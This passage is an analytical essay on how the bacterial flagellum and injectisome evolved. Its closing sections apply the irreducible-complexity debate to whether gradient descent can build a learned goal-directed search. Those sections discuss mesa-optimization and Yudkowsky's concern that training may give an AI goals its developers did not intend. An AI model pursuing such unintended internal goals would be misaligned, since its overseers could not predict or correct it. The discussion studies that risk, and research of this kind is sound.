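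Cavalier-Smith describes one such error. When a gene is duplicated and the copies take on different functions, they usually evolve very quickly for a while. A tree that contains both copies then has long branches near its root, and any other fast-evolving lineage tends to end up too close to that root. The export ATPase and its outgroup are such a pair of ancient copies. The error could work in either direction here. If the injectisome ATPases evolved quickly, they would move towards the root and hide a flagellum-first history, so finding one anyway would be more convincing. If the ATPases of a few flagella evolved quickly, they would make a flagellum-first history appear where there was none.

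The scores are good but not overwhelming. In one set of their other trees, Abby and Rocha treated branches with less than 80 per cent support as unresolved, a threshold the larger ATPase analysis would not meet. They reply that clear support is hard to get from a very large tree of short, dissimilar sequences. That is a fair explanation of the lower score, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

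A more basic limit is that the root comes from one protein family, the ATPases, so it applies to the whole machine only if the ATPase has the same history as the other parts. The ATPase seems to share their history within injectisomes, since Abby and Rocha found no well-supported conflict between the trees of the eight shared proteins. But that agreement doesn't show whether the parts shared a history before injectisomes existed. Some flagellar export continues without the ATPase, so an early exporter might have lacked one, and the flagellum and the injectisome might have acquired theirs separately.

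A second rooted family would help settle which came first. *The very early evolution of protein translocation across membranes*, a 2021 study, may provide one. Its tree places FlhA and its relatives inside the family of Ffh, a protein that helps direct newly made proteins to the membrane. But they sit at the end of a very long branch, with flagellar and type III secretion proteins mixed together. Other trees separate the two groups cleanly, so the mixing probably means that Ffh is too distant a relative to show which is older.

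Later authors have mostly adopted Abby and Rocha's conclusion without testing it again, so their papers add little to the original 84 per cent. Pais and colleagues state as fact that the injectisome evolved from the flagellar secretion system, and *From gut colonization to recurrence*, a review of *E. coli* secretion systems, attributes the injectisome's origin to gene loss and transfer between species. Other reviews, including *Recruitment of heterologous substrates by bacterial secretion systems for transkingdom translocation* and *Secretion systems shaping host–pathogen interactions in Burkholderia species*, claim only that the two systems share an ancestor.

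The distribution of the two machines is better supporting evidence because it doesn't depend on the ATPase. Abby and Rocha found flagella in 46 per cent of the genomes they examined and non-flagellar systems in 11 per cent. Andrianova and colleagues found flagellar genes in about 40 per cent of a much larger sample. Selcuk and colleagues have since traced the flagellum to the last bacterial common ancestor. If injectisomes were equally old, most major groups of bacteria must have lost them. The early gene transfers proposed by Gophna and colleagues don't remove this difficulty, because transfer should have spread injectisomes to more groups.

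Cavalier-Smith disputed the flagellum's age in 2006, arguing that the oldest branches of bacteria never had flagella, which would make the flagellum younger than the last bacterial common ancestor. The flagellum and the injectisome could also still share an ancestral exporter if the line leading to injectisomes survived for a very long time in a few bacteria, or in a form nobody has recognised. The hypothesis that the flagellum came first needs fewer assumptions and is the best supported of the three, though a rooted tree from another protein could still change that conclusion.

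### The Myxococcales system

Ten of the non-flagellar systems belong to the Myxococcales, an order of bacteria that includes the soil predator *Myxococcus xanthus*. They have the export apparatus, the ATPase, the inner ring protein SctJ and the adapter protein SctI, and a longer version also has SctD. They would not work as flagella or as ordinary injectisomes, because they lack a flagellum's stator, rod and hook, and an injectisome's secretin, needle protein and recognisable tip or pore proteins.

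Abby and Rocha combined the eight shared proteins into one alignment and used the flagellar versions as the outgroup for the non-flagellar ones. The Myxococcales systems branched off first, with at least 98 per cent bootstrap support. This suggested an intermediate stage in which a flagellum had lost the parts it needed for swimming but had not yet gained an outer-membrane channel.

Earlier researchers thought the genes in *M. xanthus* were the remains of a decaying injectisome. Decaying genes change quickly, so they could have been placed too close to the root by the error that Cavalier-Smith describes. In response, Abby and Rocha looked at relatives of *M. xanthus*. All seven available genomes from one suborder had the short version, three also had the long one, and the genes were in much the same order throughout. Yet some of these species differ more from each other than *E. coli* does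 from the cholera bacterium, judging by a gene that biologists commonly use to compare bacteria. Useless genes are unlikely to have stayed so similar for so long. Bacteria also seem to discard broken injectisomes quickly. Of 61 chromosomes and plasmids with only part of the core set, 59 had the remains or scattered parts of a flagellum and only two had those of an injectisome.

Nobody knew in 2012 what the Myxococcales system did, but biologists have since found a role for it in *M. xanthus*, which feeds on other bacteria. A cell stops when it touches its prey, and the prey dies within five to ten minutes, according to *Two reasons to kill*, a 2023 review. The killing depends on a separate machine, a pilus called Kil. *Tad pili with adaptable tips mediate contact-dependent killing during bacterial predation* (Herrou, My and colleagues, 2025) reports that the type III system gathers at the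 same point of contact. Cells without the type III system can still kill, but they can't burst the prey open to reach the nutrients inside.

Herrou and colleagues also found that the pilus can carry four different tips, which suit different prey, and that all four depend on the type III system. They suggest that the tips may work with toxic proteins from that system, though such proteins are still hypothetical. The pilus crosses the outer membrane through its own secretin, so the type III system may not need one.

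This is good evidence that the genes in *M. xanthus* are not relics, but weaker evidence about the ancestral system, because the living one has changed too. The needle protein SctF resembles flagellin, so Abby and Rocha think that the earliest non-flagellar system inherited a version of it and that the Myxococcales later lost theirs. *The evolution of protein secretion systems by co-option and tinkering* (Denise, Abby and Rocha, 2020) says only that these systems "may be representative" of the intermediates. *Discovery of a Novel Inner Membrane-Associated Bacterial Structure* (Kaplan, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2022) gives a less cautious description and calls the Myxococcales system a living example of the early stage.

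### Three sources for one channel

The secretins support the same sequence of events. If the ancestor of all injectisomes had a secretin and passed it on, the secretins of living injectisomes should form a single group. Abby and Rocha compared them with secretins from pili, from another secretion system and from viruses that infect bacteria, and found three groups:

| Injectisomes | Likely source of the secretin |
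|---|---|
| Those of *Chlamydia* and its relatives | The type II secretion system, which exports proteins from the space between the membranes |
| Most others | Possibly type IV pili |
| Those of rhizobia, which live in plant roots | Tad pili, the family that includes Kil |

The rhizobia still show traces of the change. They have two secretin genes where other bacteria have one. The gene from the Tad pilus encodes the channel. The other encodes a fragment of the kind of secretin found in most injectisomes, the part that attaches to SctD in the inner membrane. The newer secretin lacks this part, so Abby and Rocha suggest that the old fragment now links it to SctD.

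They conclude that the common ancestor had no secretin, which is the simplest explanation, particularly since the Myxococcales have none. But the rhizobia show that a bacterium can replace one secretin with another, so the relatives of *Chlamydia* might have done the same and lost every trace of the original.

The chlamydial secretin also counts against an earlier proposal that injectisomes arose in the Chlamydiae and spread to the Proteobacteria. So does the arrangement of the chlamydial injectisome genes, which lie in at least four separate places in the genome and would have needed several events to transfer. In most other bacteria with injectisomes, the genes lie together and can be transferred in one event.

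Part of the system can work without a way through the outer membrane. When researchers disable the secretin in *Salmonella*, the bacterium still exports needle protein into the space between its membranes, where the protein stays attached to the inner rings. An early version might have built a short needle there. A secretin would then have let proteins leave the cell. The pore proteins could have come later still, because a bacterium needs them to deliver proteins into a host cell but not to release proteins into its surroundings. On this account, the proteins that are all needed for delivery could have arrived one at a time. The order is partly conjecture, since the tip and pore proteins change too quickly for anyone to trace their origins.

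The secretins also bear on McGowan's argument that parts from different machines will almost never fit together. A secretin enters the outer membrane independently of the injectisome's inner rings, which then attach to it and stabilise it. A system that acquired a secretin therefore had to connect to it at only one place. If Abby and Rocha are right, this happened in injectisomes at least three times. Even if the chlamydial secretin replaced an earlier one, it still came from one machine and had to fit into another.

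### Consequences for the co-option reply

If the flagellum came first, it is a mistake to present the injectisome as its ancestor. But the injectisome and the Myxococcales system still show that the shared core is useful to bacteria that don't use it to swim.

The flagellum could still have begun as a simpler secretion system despite this result. One participant in the forum thread *Bacterial flagellum ancestral to injectisome?* says creationists often make the mistake of concluding that it had no simpler ancestor. But the injectisome can no longer be used as an example of that earlier system, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

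The new order also gives the co-option reply a reconstructed case of one complex molecular machine turning into another, which it previously lacked. The injectisome plausibly meets Behe's definition, with delivery into host cells as its function, because without its secretin the proteins meant for the host pile up between the bacterium's membranes. On Abby and Rocha's account, it arose by an indirect route. Draper had objected that the mammalian ear was too simple to test Behe's claim about systems with many parts, but the injectisome is a much closer match to such systems.

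Behe could fairly answer that the route from flagellum to injectisome began with a finished machine, the same complaint he made about Pennock's chronometer. Injectisomes need fewer than half as many genes as flagella, so much of the change was loss, and most of the remaining parts already fitted one another. The comparison with the chronometer is not exact, because the injectisome also gained parts that it now can't work without, but converting a flagellum is still easier than building the first one.

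Some conversions also happen much more often than others. Denise and colleagues compare the injectisome with the type IV secretion system, which many bacteria use to pass DNA to one another. That system already exports a protein attached to the DNA, so it needs few changes to become a dedicated protein exporter, and this has happened many times. Turning it into a machine that takes up DNA, a type first discovered in *Helicobacter pylori*, required many more changes and seems to have happened only once. All known injectisomes also trace back to a single conversion of a flagellum.

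## How the flagellum could have been built from earlier systems

The injectisome probably descends from the flagellum, so it can't show what the flagellum descends from. In 2003 Matzke proposed that the flagellum evolved through six working systems, each of which gave the cell some benefit. He later described himself at that time as "a dedicated enthusiast rather than a professional". In 2006 he still agreed with about 90 per cent of the model.

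For every part, he wanted a plausible ancestral protein that did another job, a fairly likely mutation that would be enough to recruit it, and a result useful enough for selection to keep. He started with a bacterium that already had two membranes, a cell wall, the general export routes, a way of sensing its surroundings and an ATP synthase.

| Stage | Proposed benefit | Living analogue | Strength of the evidence |
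|---|---|---|---|
| Export apparatus | Moves chosen proteins across the inner membrane | The core of the injectisome, though it is probably younger than the flagellum | Fair for the ATPase; nobody has found an exporter of the right age |
| Secretion system | Releases large or harmful proteins outside the cell | Secretion systems that use secretins | Good that bacteria recruit secretins; weak that this ancestor had one |
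| Adhesion system | Holds the cell to a surface | The sticky filament cap of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | Good for the benefit; weak for the ancestral protein |
| Pilus | Extends the cell's reach | The Hrp pilus of bacteria that infect plants | Good for the benefit; weak for the ancestral protein |
| Undirected motility | Takes cells away from crowded places | The rotating filaments of archaea | Good for the source of the stator; weak for how it joined the pilus |
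| Directed motility | Takes cells towards food and away from harm | Motors that steer by stopping and starting | Good for the sensing proteins; weak for their link to the rotor |

### From an exporter to a swimmer

In Matzke's model, an ancestor of FliF formed a pore in the inner membrane. Ancestors of FlhA and FlhB made the pore selective, and an ATP-splitting complex later powered it. The cell could then control the export of certain proteins separately from those using the general route. Matzke conceded that nobody had found a living exporter that branched off before the flagellum, which he called a valid point against the model, but he predicted that someone would find one. In 2003 he could reasonably blame a shortage of data, since biologists had only about 112 complete bacterial genomes, at least two-thirds of them from bacteria that live in or on larger organisms. That explanation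 is weaker now, because Abby and Rocha searched more than ten times as many genomes, and in their tree every injectisome descends from a flagellum.

The second stage gave the exporter its own way through the outer membrane. Small proteins could have escaped through pores in other systems, but the cell wall blocks folded proteins larger than about 50 kilodaltons, or roughly 450 amino acids. A bacterium that released larger proteins, such as digestive enzymes, would have benefited from a direct channel, which a secretin could have provided. Injectisomes seem to have acquired secretins several times, so a step like this is plausible. But flagella have no secretin today. Matzke suggested that the flagellum's secretin later became the P-ring, and that a small protein that had helped insert it into the membrane became the L-ring. In 2006, he and Pallen found no firm relatives of either ring protein,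 so this is still a guess.

In the third stage, a secreted protein stuck to the rim of the channel and helped the cell cling to surfaces. Some flagellar parts still do this. FliD, the filament's cap, binds *P. aeruginosa* to the mucus in human airways, and mutants without flagellin can still stick. A later mutation that let rings of the sticky protein stack up would have produced a tube, or pilus. Small changes can make proteins join into long chains, as a single altered amino acid does to haemoglobin in sickle-cell disease. The Hrp pilus, which grows from an injectisome, can be about as long as a flagellar filament.

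A pilus stage would explain why the flagellum grows at its tip. An exporter that sends proteins straight out of the cell can add them only at the far end of the filament. The systems that build type IV pili instead release the subunits between the membranes and then push the pilus out from its base.

The first filament could plausibly have been made of a single kind of protein, although it might have grown slowly and wasted many subunits. Flagellin forms filaments by itself in a test tube. The flagellum at the end of a *Vibrio* cell grows normally without its cap, probably because a membrane sheath keeps the subunits from drifting away. A filament made of one protein has no junctions, so it needs no junction proteins. These points weaken Brian Miller's objection, in *Advances in biology discredit argument that cooption can explain irreducible complexity*, that the first filament needed flagellin,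 a cap and two junction proteins all at once.

Matzke counts only the next step, from a pilus to a rotating filament, as a major change of function. In this step, an ion-driven complex that already powered something else began to turn the pilus at its base. The filament did not need a particular shape, because at this scale turning almost any lopsided object moves a cell. The closest parallel is in archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. They swim with rotating filaments that are thinner than bacterial flagella, have no central channel and grow from the base. These filaments evolved separately from bacterial flagella, and their proteins are related to those of type IV pili. So another family of machines includes both pili and rotary swimming organs, though the relationship alone does not establish that the pili came first.

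The weak point is FliG, the part of the rotor that the stator pushes. Matzke originally derived it from a fragment of a protein that stator-like complexes already act on, so the stator and FliG would have arrived together, already interacting. By 2006 he had replaced this with a possible link to the magnesium transporter MgtE. If that link is real, the interaction between FliG and the stator had to evolve separately, which makes the step harder than he first proposed.

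Directed motility is easier to explain. The proteins that control when a flagellum switches direction also control the filaments of archaea and the twitching movement of some pili, so they did not have to evolve along with the flagellum. In the model, a hypothetical mutation made an ancestor of FliN bind to the rotor and jam it, and an existing signalling protein released the rotor when conditions favoured movement. *Cereibacter sphaeroides* steers with a motor that only stops and starts. While the motor is stopped, random jostling by water molecules (Brownian motion) turns the cell in a new direction. This is good evidence that the first steering system did not need a motor that could reverse.

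### Whether feeble swimming would have helped

Selection could favour the fifth stage only if a very poor flagellum was better than none. Rizzotti had earlier proposed that the first rotating filament stirred the water and so brought in more food. Matzke rejects this because small molecules diffuse across such short distances faster than stirring can carry them. To collect even 10 per cent more food by moving through the water, a bacterium would have to swim at about 700 micrometres a second, more than twenty times as fast as *E. coli*.

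He argues that crude swimming instead helped cells leave places where others had used up the food. A cell that can't swim drifts a distance x by Brownian motion in an average time of

t = x² / 2D,

where D is its diffusion coefficient, a measure of how readily it spreads. A cell 2 micrometres across drifts its own width in about nine seconds. Drifting a hundred times as far takes ten thousand times as long, or 26 hours.

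Swimming increases D, but the same jostling keeps turning the cell, so it moves in short runs in random directions. For a round cell, the improvement has the form

D(swimming) / D(drifting) = 1 + kv²r⁴,

where v is its speed, r its radius and k a constant. Large cells gain much more, because they drift less to begin with and hold their course for longer. Using equations that Dusenbery had derived for small swimmers, Matzke calculated how fast a cell must swim to double D. A cell 0.6 micrometres across needs a speed of about 10 micrometres a second, which is ordinary for *E. coli*. A cell 2 micrometres across needs a tenth of that speed, and one 6 micrometres across needs a hundredth, which might take only one turn of the filament per second. The cost also falls with size. Ten flagella would use half the carbon in a cell 0.4 micrometres across but only about 0.2 per cent in the 6-micrometre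 cell.

The calculation leaves out currents and turbulence, which spread bacteria much further than Brownian motion does, and nobody knows how large the ancestral cell was. But it answers the objection that a flagellum is worthless until it works well. Biologists could also test its prediction that, where dispersal is advantageous, large bacteria will keep badly damaged flagella that still turn, while small ones will lose them.

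### The export ATPase and the ATP synthase

FliI, the flagellum's export ATPase, provides some of the best evidence that part of the flagellum once had a different function. About 30 per cent of its amino acids match those of β, one of the two proteins that form the ring-shaped head of the ATP synthase. The other protein, α, arose from the same ancestral gene as β through duplication. Bacteria, archaea and eukaryotes all have versions of both proteins, so the duplication probably happened before their last common ancestor lived. In family trees of these proteins, FliI branches off before the duplication. Its lineage would then be older than the last common ancestor of all life, and there is no similar evidence that flagella are that old. The ancestor of FliI therefore probably did something else, although the tree doesn't show what. If FliI evolved unusually fast, however, it may have branched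 off later than the tree shows.

A confirmed prediction provides further evidence that the synthase and the exporter are related. Matzke predicted in 2003 that FliH, which links FliI to the structure around it, would be homologous to b, the protein that forms the synthase's outer stalk. By 2006, sequence comparisons had confirmed this for one end of FliH and matched the other end to a second synthase protein, δ, which he had not predicted.

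His bolder suggestion, that nearly the whole synthase became the core of the exporter, has held up poorly. It implied one FliP and about twelve copies of FliQ per flagellum, and he noted that an existing estimate of four or five FliP would have to be wrong. Later structures showed five FliP and four FliQ. In 2006 he had already withdrawn his proposal that FliJ, FliO and FliP had relatives in the synthase.

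An experiment with FliJ shows why a mechanical resemblance is poor evidence of ancestry. According to *Catalytic robustness and torque generation of the F1-ATPase*, researchers put FliJ into the synthase's ring in place of the central shaft. The ring turned it in one direction with about a tenth of the normal torque. When they put FliJ into the ring of a V-ATPase, the torque was comparable to that of the native pump. FliJ has no sequence homology with the synthase's shaft and carries the opposite electric charge, but it is a coiled rod of about the right length, which seems to be enough for the ring to turn it. The result makes it more plausible that an existing motor can accept a new part, but it doesn't show that FliJ and the synthase's shaft are homologous.

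### The stator and its relatives

The stator belongs to a large family of ion-driven complexes, most of which have nothing to do with flagella. ExbBD powers the uptake of iron and other nutrients through the outer membrane. TolQR helps the cell divide and maintain that membrane. Related complexes power gliding or defend bacteria against viruses. These complexes, like the stator, have five A proteins around two B proteins. *Torque-generating units of the bacterial flagellar motor are rotary motors* (Hosu, 2025) concludes from tests in *E. coli* that the stator's A ring turns.

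In *Evolution and structural diversity of the MotAB stator* (2025), Puente-Lelievre, Ridone and colleagues, including Matzke, compared 379 A proteins from 205 genomes, along with their B partners. Of the A proteins, 107 belonged to flagellar stators and 272 to other complexes. The two sets formed separate groups in the family tree, so the flagellar stators seem to have a single origin. They share features that their relatives lack, including a longer plug on the B protein, which stops ions leaking through until the stator joins a motor.

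As in the early studies of the injectisome, a clean split doesn't settle what the ancestor was, which in this case could have been a transporter or a motor. Puente-Lelievre and colleagues had no outgroup, so they estimated the root from a model of how fast sequences change. Other evidence favours a transporter or some other general-purpose complex. The non-flagellar relatives do many different jobs, and some archaea have them even though archaea don't have bacterial flagella.

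The team also calculated the sequences of ancestral stators and used the protein-structure program AlphaFold to predict their shapes. The most important difference is in the part of the A protein that pushes the rotor. This part has five helices in *E. coli* and four in many other bacteria, but only two or three in the non-flagellar complexes. In the paper's results, the first flagellar version has three helices, but in its discussion the ancestor is more like the four-helix type. An ancestor with three helices would leave a smaller gap between a transporter and a stator. Either way, the pushing surface grew after stators had begun to turn flagella.

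To find out how much *E. coli* depends on this surface, Puente-Lelievre and colleagues deleted parts of it in eight different ways. None of the altered stators let the cells swim. By Muller's argument, though, a region that is essential now may not have been essential in the ancestor. Finnigan and colleagues tested the ancient proton pump in living cells, but Puente-Lelievre's team did not do the same with its reconstructed proteins, so whether they could have turned a rotor is unknown.

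Two members of that team had already tried to combine the two kinds of machine. In *Hybrid Exb/Mot stators require substitutions distant from the chimeric pore*, Ridone and Baker (2024) replaced parts of a working sodium-driven stator with the matching parts of ExbBD. Only one of the 14 hybrids let *E. coli* swim. It contained the shortest piece of ExbD, 17 amino acids in the ion channel. Ridone and Baker then selected for faster swimmers and found improving mutations far from the transplanted piece, in the A protein and in the part of the B protein that binds the cell wall. Good swimming took three such changes, according to *A very versatile molecular machine* (Manson, 2024).

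Manson found it surprising that so few hybrids worked, since his laboratory had easily joined two related sensor proteins. He reports that the biophysicist Richard Berry thought it remarkable that any worked. A stator has to attach to the cell wall, fit the rotor and open its channel only when it is in place, while ExbBD does none of this, and the two have been evolving separately for a very long time. Closer relatives are much easier to combine. In *Functional chimeras of flagellar stator proteins*, Nishino, Onoue and colleagues (2015) joined the B proteins of two flagellar stators in three ways, and all three worked, though only weakly in *E. coli*.

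One success in 14 does not estimate the odds that evolution faced, because the researchers tried a few large replacements in highly specialised modern proteins, whereas an ancestral population could have tried enormous numbers of small changes in proteins that had not yet specialised. The working hybrid shows that part of a transporter's ion channel can drive a flagellum, and that mutations can improve a poor fit afterwards, much as Draper had supposed. But the rest of the hybrid still came from a stator, including the surface that pushes the rotor. The experiment did not address the harder question of how a transporter first acquired that surface.

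### Whether one gene gave rise to the core

Related proteins outside the flagellum explain the origin of only some of its parts. Liu and Ochman (2007), in *Stepwise formation of the bacterial flagellar system*, argued that most of the others arose from parts of the flagellum itself. They searched the genomes of 41 flagellated species and identified 24 structural genes as present in the common ancestor of all bacteria. Many of these genes resembled only one another. Liu and Ochman concluded that the core had arisen by successive duplication of a few genes, "or perhaps even a single, precursor gene", and that the parts had appeared in roughly the order in which a cell now assembles them.

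If all the core flagellar genes were copies of one original gene, the co-option reply would need hardly any parts from other systems. Matzke objected at once in *Flagellum evolution paper exhibits canine qualities* (The Panda's Thumb, 2007). FliI is closely related to the ATP synthase, and MotA to ExbB. Both of these outside families are widespread and do other work, so it is very hard to see how FliI and MotA could be copies of one flagellar gene. He accepted that the rod, hook and filament proteins arose by duplication, but they make up only about half of the core.

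The method was also flawed. Liu and Ochman compared proteins with BLAST, a standard search program that gives each match an E-value, the number of equally good matches expected by chance. A value far below 1 suggests common ancestry. BLAST normally filters out repetitive stretches and other features that make unrelated proteins look alike, but Liu and Ochman ran their searches with this filter off. They also calculated each E-value as though that comparison were the only one, even though the E-value depends on how much sequence the search covers.

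In The Panda's Thumb's *Flagellum evolution kerfluffle continued* (2007), Matzke repeated the searches for flagellin. Its match with the cap protein FliD shows the effect of each correction:

| Search | E-value |
|---|---|
| Filter off, one protein | 0.000000009 |
| Filter on, one protein | 0.000007 |
| Filter on, allowing for 23 proteins | 0.008 |
| Filter on, allowing for 23 proteins in 41 genomes | 8 |

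In the last row, chance alone would produce eight matches this good. Of the five significant matches Liu and Ochman had reported for flagellin, two remained significant with the filter on, and none did after the full correction. The test covered one protein in one species, and the lack of a significant match does not prove that two proteins are unrelated. For instance, the test found no significant match between flagellin and the junction protein FlgL, although more sensitive searches show that they are homologs.

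Liu and Ochman published a correction, reprinted in The Panda's Thumb's *Correction to Liu & Ochman paper* (2007). They acknowledged that the filter had been off and that they had used a looser threshold than they had stated. At that threshold, the core proteins had 70 matches to non-flagellar proteins in *E. coli*, not 24. Liu and Ochman maintained that their conclusions stood. This is hard to accept, because the single-gene idea relied on the core proteins resembling one another more than they resembled anything else, and the number of outside matches had almost tripled.

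The proposed order of appearance is also doubtful because only a rooted tree can show which copy came first, and Liu and Ochman had not provided one. Ford Doolittle and Olga Zhaxybayeva made this point in a commentary quoted in Matzke's *Current Biology on flagellum evolution* (The Panda's Thumb, 2007). They also doubted that the core genes had nearly always been passed down together, since many of the individual gene trees were too weak to show whether a gene had been transferred between species.

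The narrower conclusion, that duplication produced most of the rod, hook and filament, still stands. Pallen and Matzke had traced these proteins to two ancestors. Liu and Ochman's trees joined the two families into one, which Matzke thought likely, but nearly all the branches had bootstrap support of 75 per cent or less. Cavalier-Smith also derives the rod and hook proteins from one gene by repeated duplication, but he starts from a nozzle that secreted slime rather than an exporter that built a pilus. The duplications are therefore compatible with more than one idea of what the first system did.

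### A complete flagellum in the last bacterial common ancestor

The list of 24 core genes outlasted the theory about their origin, but it left a puzzle because well-studied bacteria need more than 40 genes to build, run and control a flagellum. Either the last bacterial common ancestor had a simpler flagellum that different lineages later elaborated, or it already had the other genes and they changed so much that searches missed them. In June 2026, Selcuk and colleagues tried to decide between these explanations by combining sensitive sequence searches with short patterns typical of each protein, gene trees and the positions of genes beside other flagellar genes.

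Their answer was the second. With the 28 gene families they added, the ancestor's flagellum had 52 genes. It had a complete export apparatus, base, rod, hook, filament and motor, and more components than most living flagella have. Doolittle and Zhaxybayeva's warning about gene transfer still matters, because a gene that spread widely between species could look older than it is. Using gene trees and neighbouring genes reduces that risk, and transfer is unlikely to explain most of the 28.

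Simpler living flagella are therefore mostly the result of loss, as in *E. coli*, which lost the E-ring. *The common origin and degenerative evolution of flagella in Actinobacteria* reports a similar history of loss in a large group that includes many soil bacteria. The group's flagellated members form a single cluster in a tree built from twelve core proteins, which suggests a swimming ancestor. Single-celled species that live in water have tended to keep their flagella, while most species that grow as threads on land have none.

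In 2003, Matzke thought that some of the unusual flagella in living bacteria might be early offshoots, though he suspected that most were later modifications. The 52-gene ancestor makes early offshoots much less likely. Some living species may also lack parts that the first flagellum had, so a missing part isn't evidence that the first flagellum lacked it. All of Matzke's six stages, and most of the later improvements, would have to have occurred before the last bacterial common ancestor, and no living flagellum preserves any of them.

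Homologs can still provide evidence about the time before the ancestor. If the ancestor already had separate rod, hook and filament proteins, the duplications that produced them were older, and comparing the copies gives information about that earlier period. Comparisons with relatives outside the flagellum, such as the ATP synthase and ExbBD, can also give such information. Both kinds of comparison reveal more about where individual parts came from than about the order in which they came together.

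### Two readings of the missing stages

Critics of evolutionary theory object mainly that the intermediate stages are missing. Dembski called his reply to Matzke *Biology in the subjunctive mood*, after the grammatical form for what might have been. The complaint is partly fair. Matzke shows that secretion, adhesion and pili are useful to living bacteria, but not that the flagellum's ancestors went through those stages in that order. The 52-gene ancestor strengthens the complaint because it rules out simpler flagella as surviving intermediates. *More obsolete Dawkinsian evidence for evolution* makes a related criticism of Richard Dawkins, whose book *The God Delusion* (2006) gave prominence to the injectisome-first history, which the evidence no longer supports.

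Biologists generally treat the gap as missing information about a process they accept for other reasons. Wolchover states as fact that the motor evolved in stages. Manson calls Behe's argument flawed because parts of the flagellum do other jobs elsewhere in the cell, but adds that it is "still not clear exactly how they were recruited". These positions are consistent, since one can have good evidence that a machine has older relatives without knowing the steps that connect them. Living intermediates could be absent because cells with complete flagella outcompeted those with partial ones, or because the intermediates never existed, so their absence is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

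The homologs count against Behe's argument, but less than biologists sometimes suggest. Behe accepts common descent, so he can agree that the stator and ExbBD share an ancestor and still deny that unguided mutations could have turned one into the other. The useful evidence against him shows that some steps are smaller and easier than he supposes. Slow swimming would have helped a large cell, flagellin can form a filament without a cap, and a poorly fitting stator can improve by single mutations. But nobody has yet shown how the stator first engaged the rotor or found an exporter older than the flagellum, so his doubts about those two steps remain unanswered.

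## The argument that training cannot reach a learned goal-directed search

Behe's unanswered doubts about the flagellum concern steps that may have brought no benefit until other parts were in place. The same doubt applies to learned search. If the parts of a search are useless on their own, training should not produce it, however useful it would be once complete.

### The argument in premises

Suppose researchers train a network to solve mazes. They give it a new maze each time, and each training step adjusts its weights so that its moves come closer to the correct ones. To solve a maze by search, the network needs four parts.

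| Part | Its job in the maze | Why it seems useless alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model of outcomes | Works out where each move would lead | The network makes the same moves as before if it never compares the outcomes |
| Generator of options | Produces possible routes | The network can only pick among the routes blindly |
| Evaluator tied to a goal | Scores a route by whether it reaches the exit | There are no routes to score |
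| Link from result to action | Makes the network follow the best route | There is no result to follow |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A learned search needs all four parts.
2. No part lowers the network's error unless the other three are present.
3. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change lowers the error immediately.
4. So while some of the parts are missing, gradient descent doesn't build the others.
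5. An untrained network has none of them, so gradient descent doesn't build a learned search.

The first premise is close to a definition, since a network can hardly evaluate options against a goal without estimating their outcomes. The second is much more doubtful, because it holds only if the parts have no other use. A model of outcomes may well have no use in a network that only chooses moves. But if researchers also trained the network to predict what it would encounter after each move, the model would reduce the error immediately and would already exist when an evaluator began to form. This is the co-option reply again, and only experiments on trained networks can show how often it applies.

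The second premise also treats each part as either present or absent. In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant describes search as a continuum. A program is more search-like if it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so if it goes directly from an input to an action. Another participant expects a network to learn many rules of thumb and use them to search more efficiently. A maze-solver might start with rules that suggest a move, then learn to compare the two best suggestions, and later learn to look several moves ahead. But gradient descent could follow that path only if the first crude comparisons already lowered the error.

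The argument may also prove too much. Natural selection can't plan ahead either, yet it produced people, who can. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the human brain as a product of evolution that runs goal-directed searches of its own, and offers this as an analogy and "to some extent, an existence proof". If one replaced "gradient descent" with "natural selection" and "error" with "reproductive failure", the five lines above would seem to rule out the brain. Anyone who defends the argument therefore has to explain why gradient descent is worse than natural selection at producing a goal-directed search.

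### The argument from loops

*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, a LessWrong post, offers such an explanation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that evolution gave people desires of their own, such as a desire for sex that persists when contraception prevents children, and that training may similarly give an AI goals its developers didn't intend. The post's author accepts that trained networks can acquire values but doubts that these will take the form of an internal search for whatever scores highest on a stored objective.

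A search normally repeats a process, producing one candidate after another and evaluating each in the same way. Living things repeat processes easily because their structures persist. A cell can use one gene to make the same protein many times, and a neuron can fire over and over. A single mutation that adds a structure to the brain may therefore add a process that runs throughout an animal's life.

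An ordinary network uses each weight once in a forward pass, the single run from input to output. To evaluate ten candidates in turn, it would need ten copies of the evaluator at different depths, each with its own weights. The author calls this an "incredibly gerrymandered setup" and argues that gradient descent would produce matching copies only by a remarkable coincidence, because it improves each weight as if the others were fixed.

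Networks reuse their weights more than this argument allows. The author concedes in a footnote that recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves, are an exception. Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, apply the same weights at every position in a text, so one evaluator could in principle score several candidates at once. A language model also runs again, with the same weights, for each word or part of a word it writes.

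When a commenter asked whether long written reasoning was a kind of loop, the author agreed but distinguished it from search within a single forward pass. The author also accepted that language models can think through several ideas in words, rank them and pick the best. A model that does this needs no extra copies of its weights for each comparison, so the argument from loops applies at most to search that takes place entirely within one pass.

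The author has changed position twice even on this point. Before finishing the post, the author found a paper suggesting that trained transformers sometimes run something like gradient descent internally, and withdrew the argument as refuted. The author later reinstated it because the result came from a simplified one-layer transformer trained on very particular problems, and now holds again that looping optimizers are generally hard for gradient descent to reach. This seems a reasonable reading of one narrow result. One example is enough to refute the claim that gradient descent can't reach any internal optimizer, but it is weak evidence about how many others it can reach.

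The comments under the post suggest two possible explanations for the result. The first is that self-attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, is already close to a step of gradient descent. Training would then have little to build, though procedures less like self-attention might still be hard to reach. The second is that training will reinforce the computation of a single optimization step if it lowers the error, even when no other layer does anything similar.

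A loop can grow one step at a time if every repetition helps as soon as it appears, so the network never has to acquire ten matching evaluators at once. But this doesn't explain where the first step comes from. A step of gradient descent doesn't need a separate generator of options, because it improves one candidate by following a slope. A network that compares routes through a maze does need one, so the second premise still has to be answered for that kind of network.

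### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

A related post, *why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, also concludes that evolution is more likely than training to produce an internal search. In the comments, however, its author adds a point against this conclusion. A training step changes many weights, whereas natural selection can change "one thing at a time", so each evolutionary change must be useful by itself to spread. Training might therefore build procedures that become useful only once several of their steps are in place. Another participant replies that gradient descent also seems to require each weight's change to be beneficial, and at a much finer grain than evolution does.

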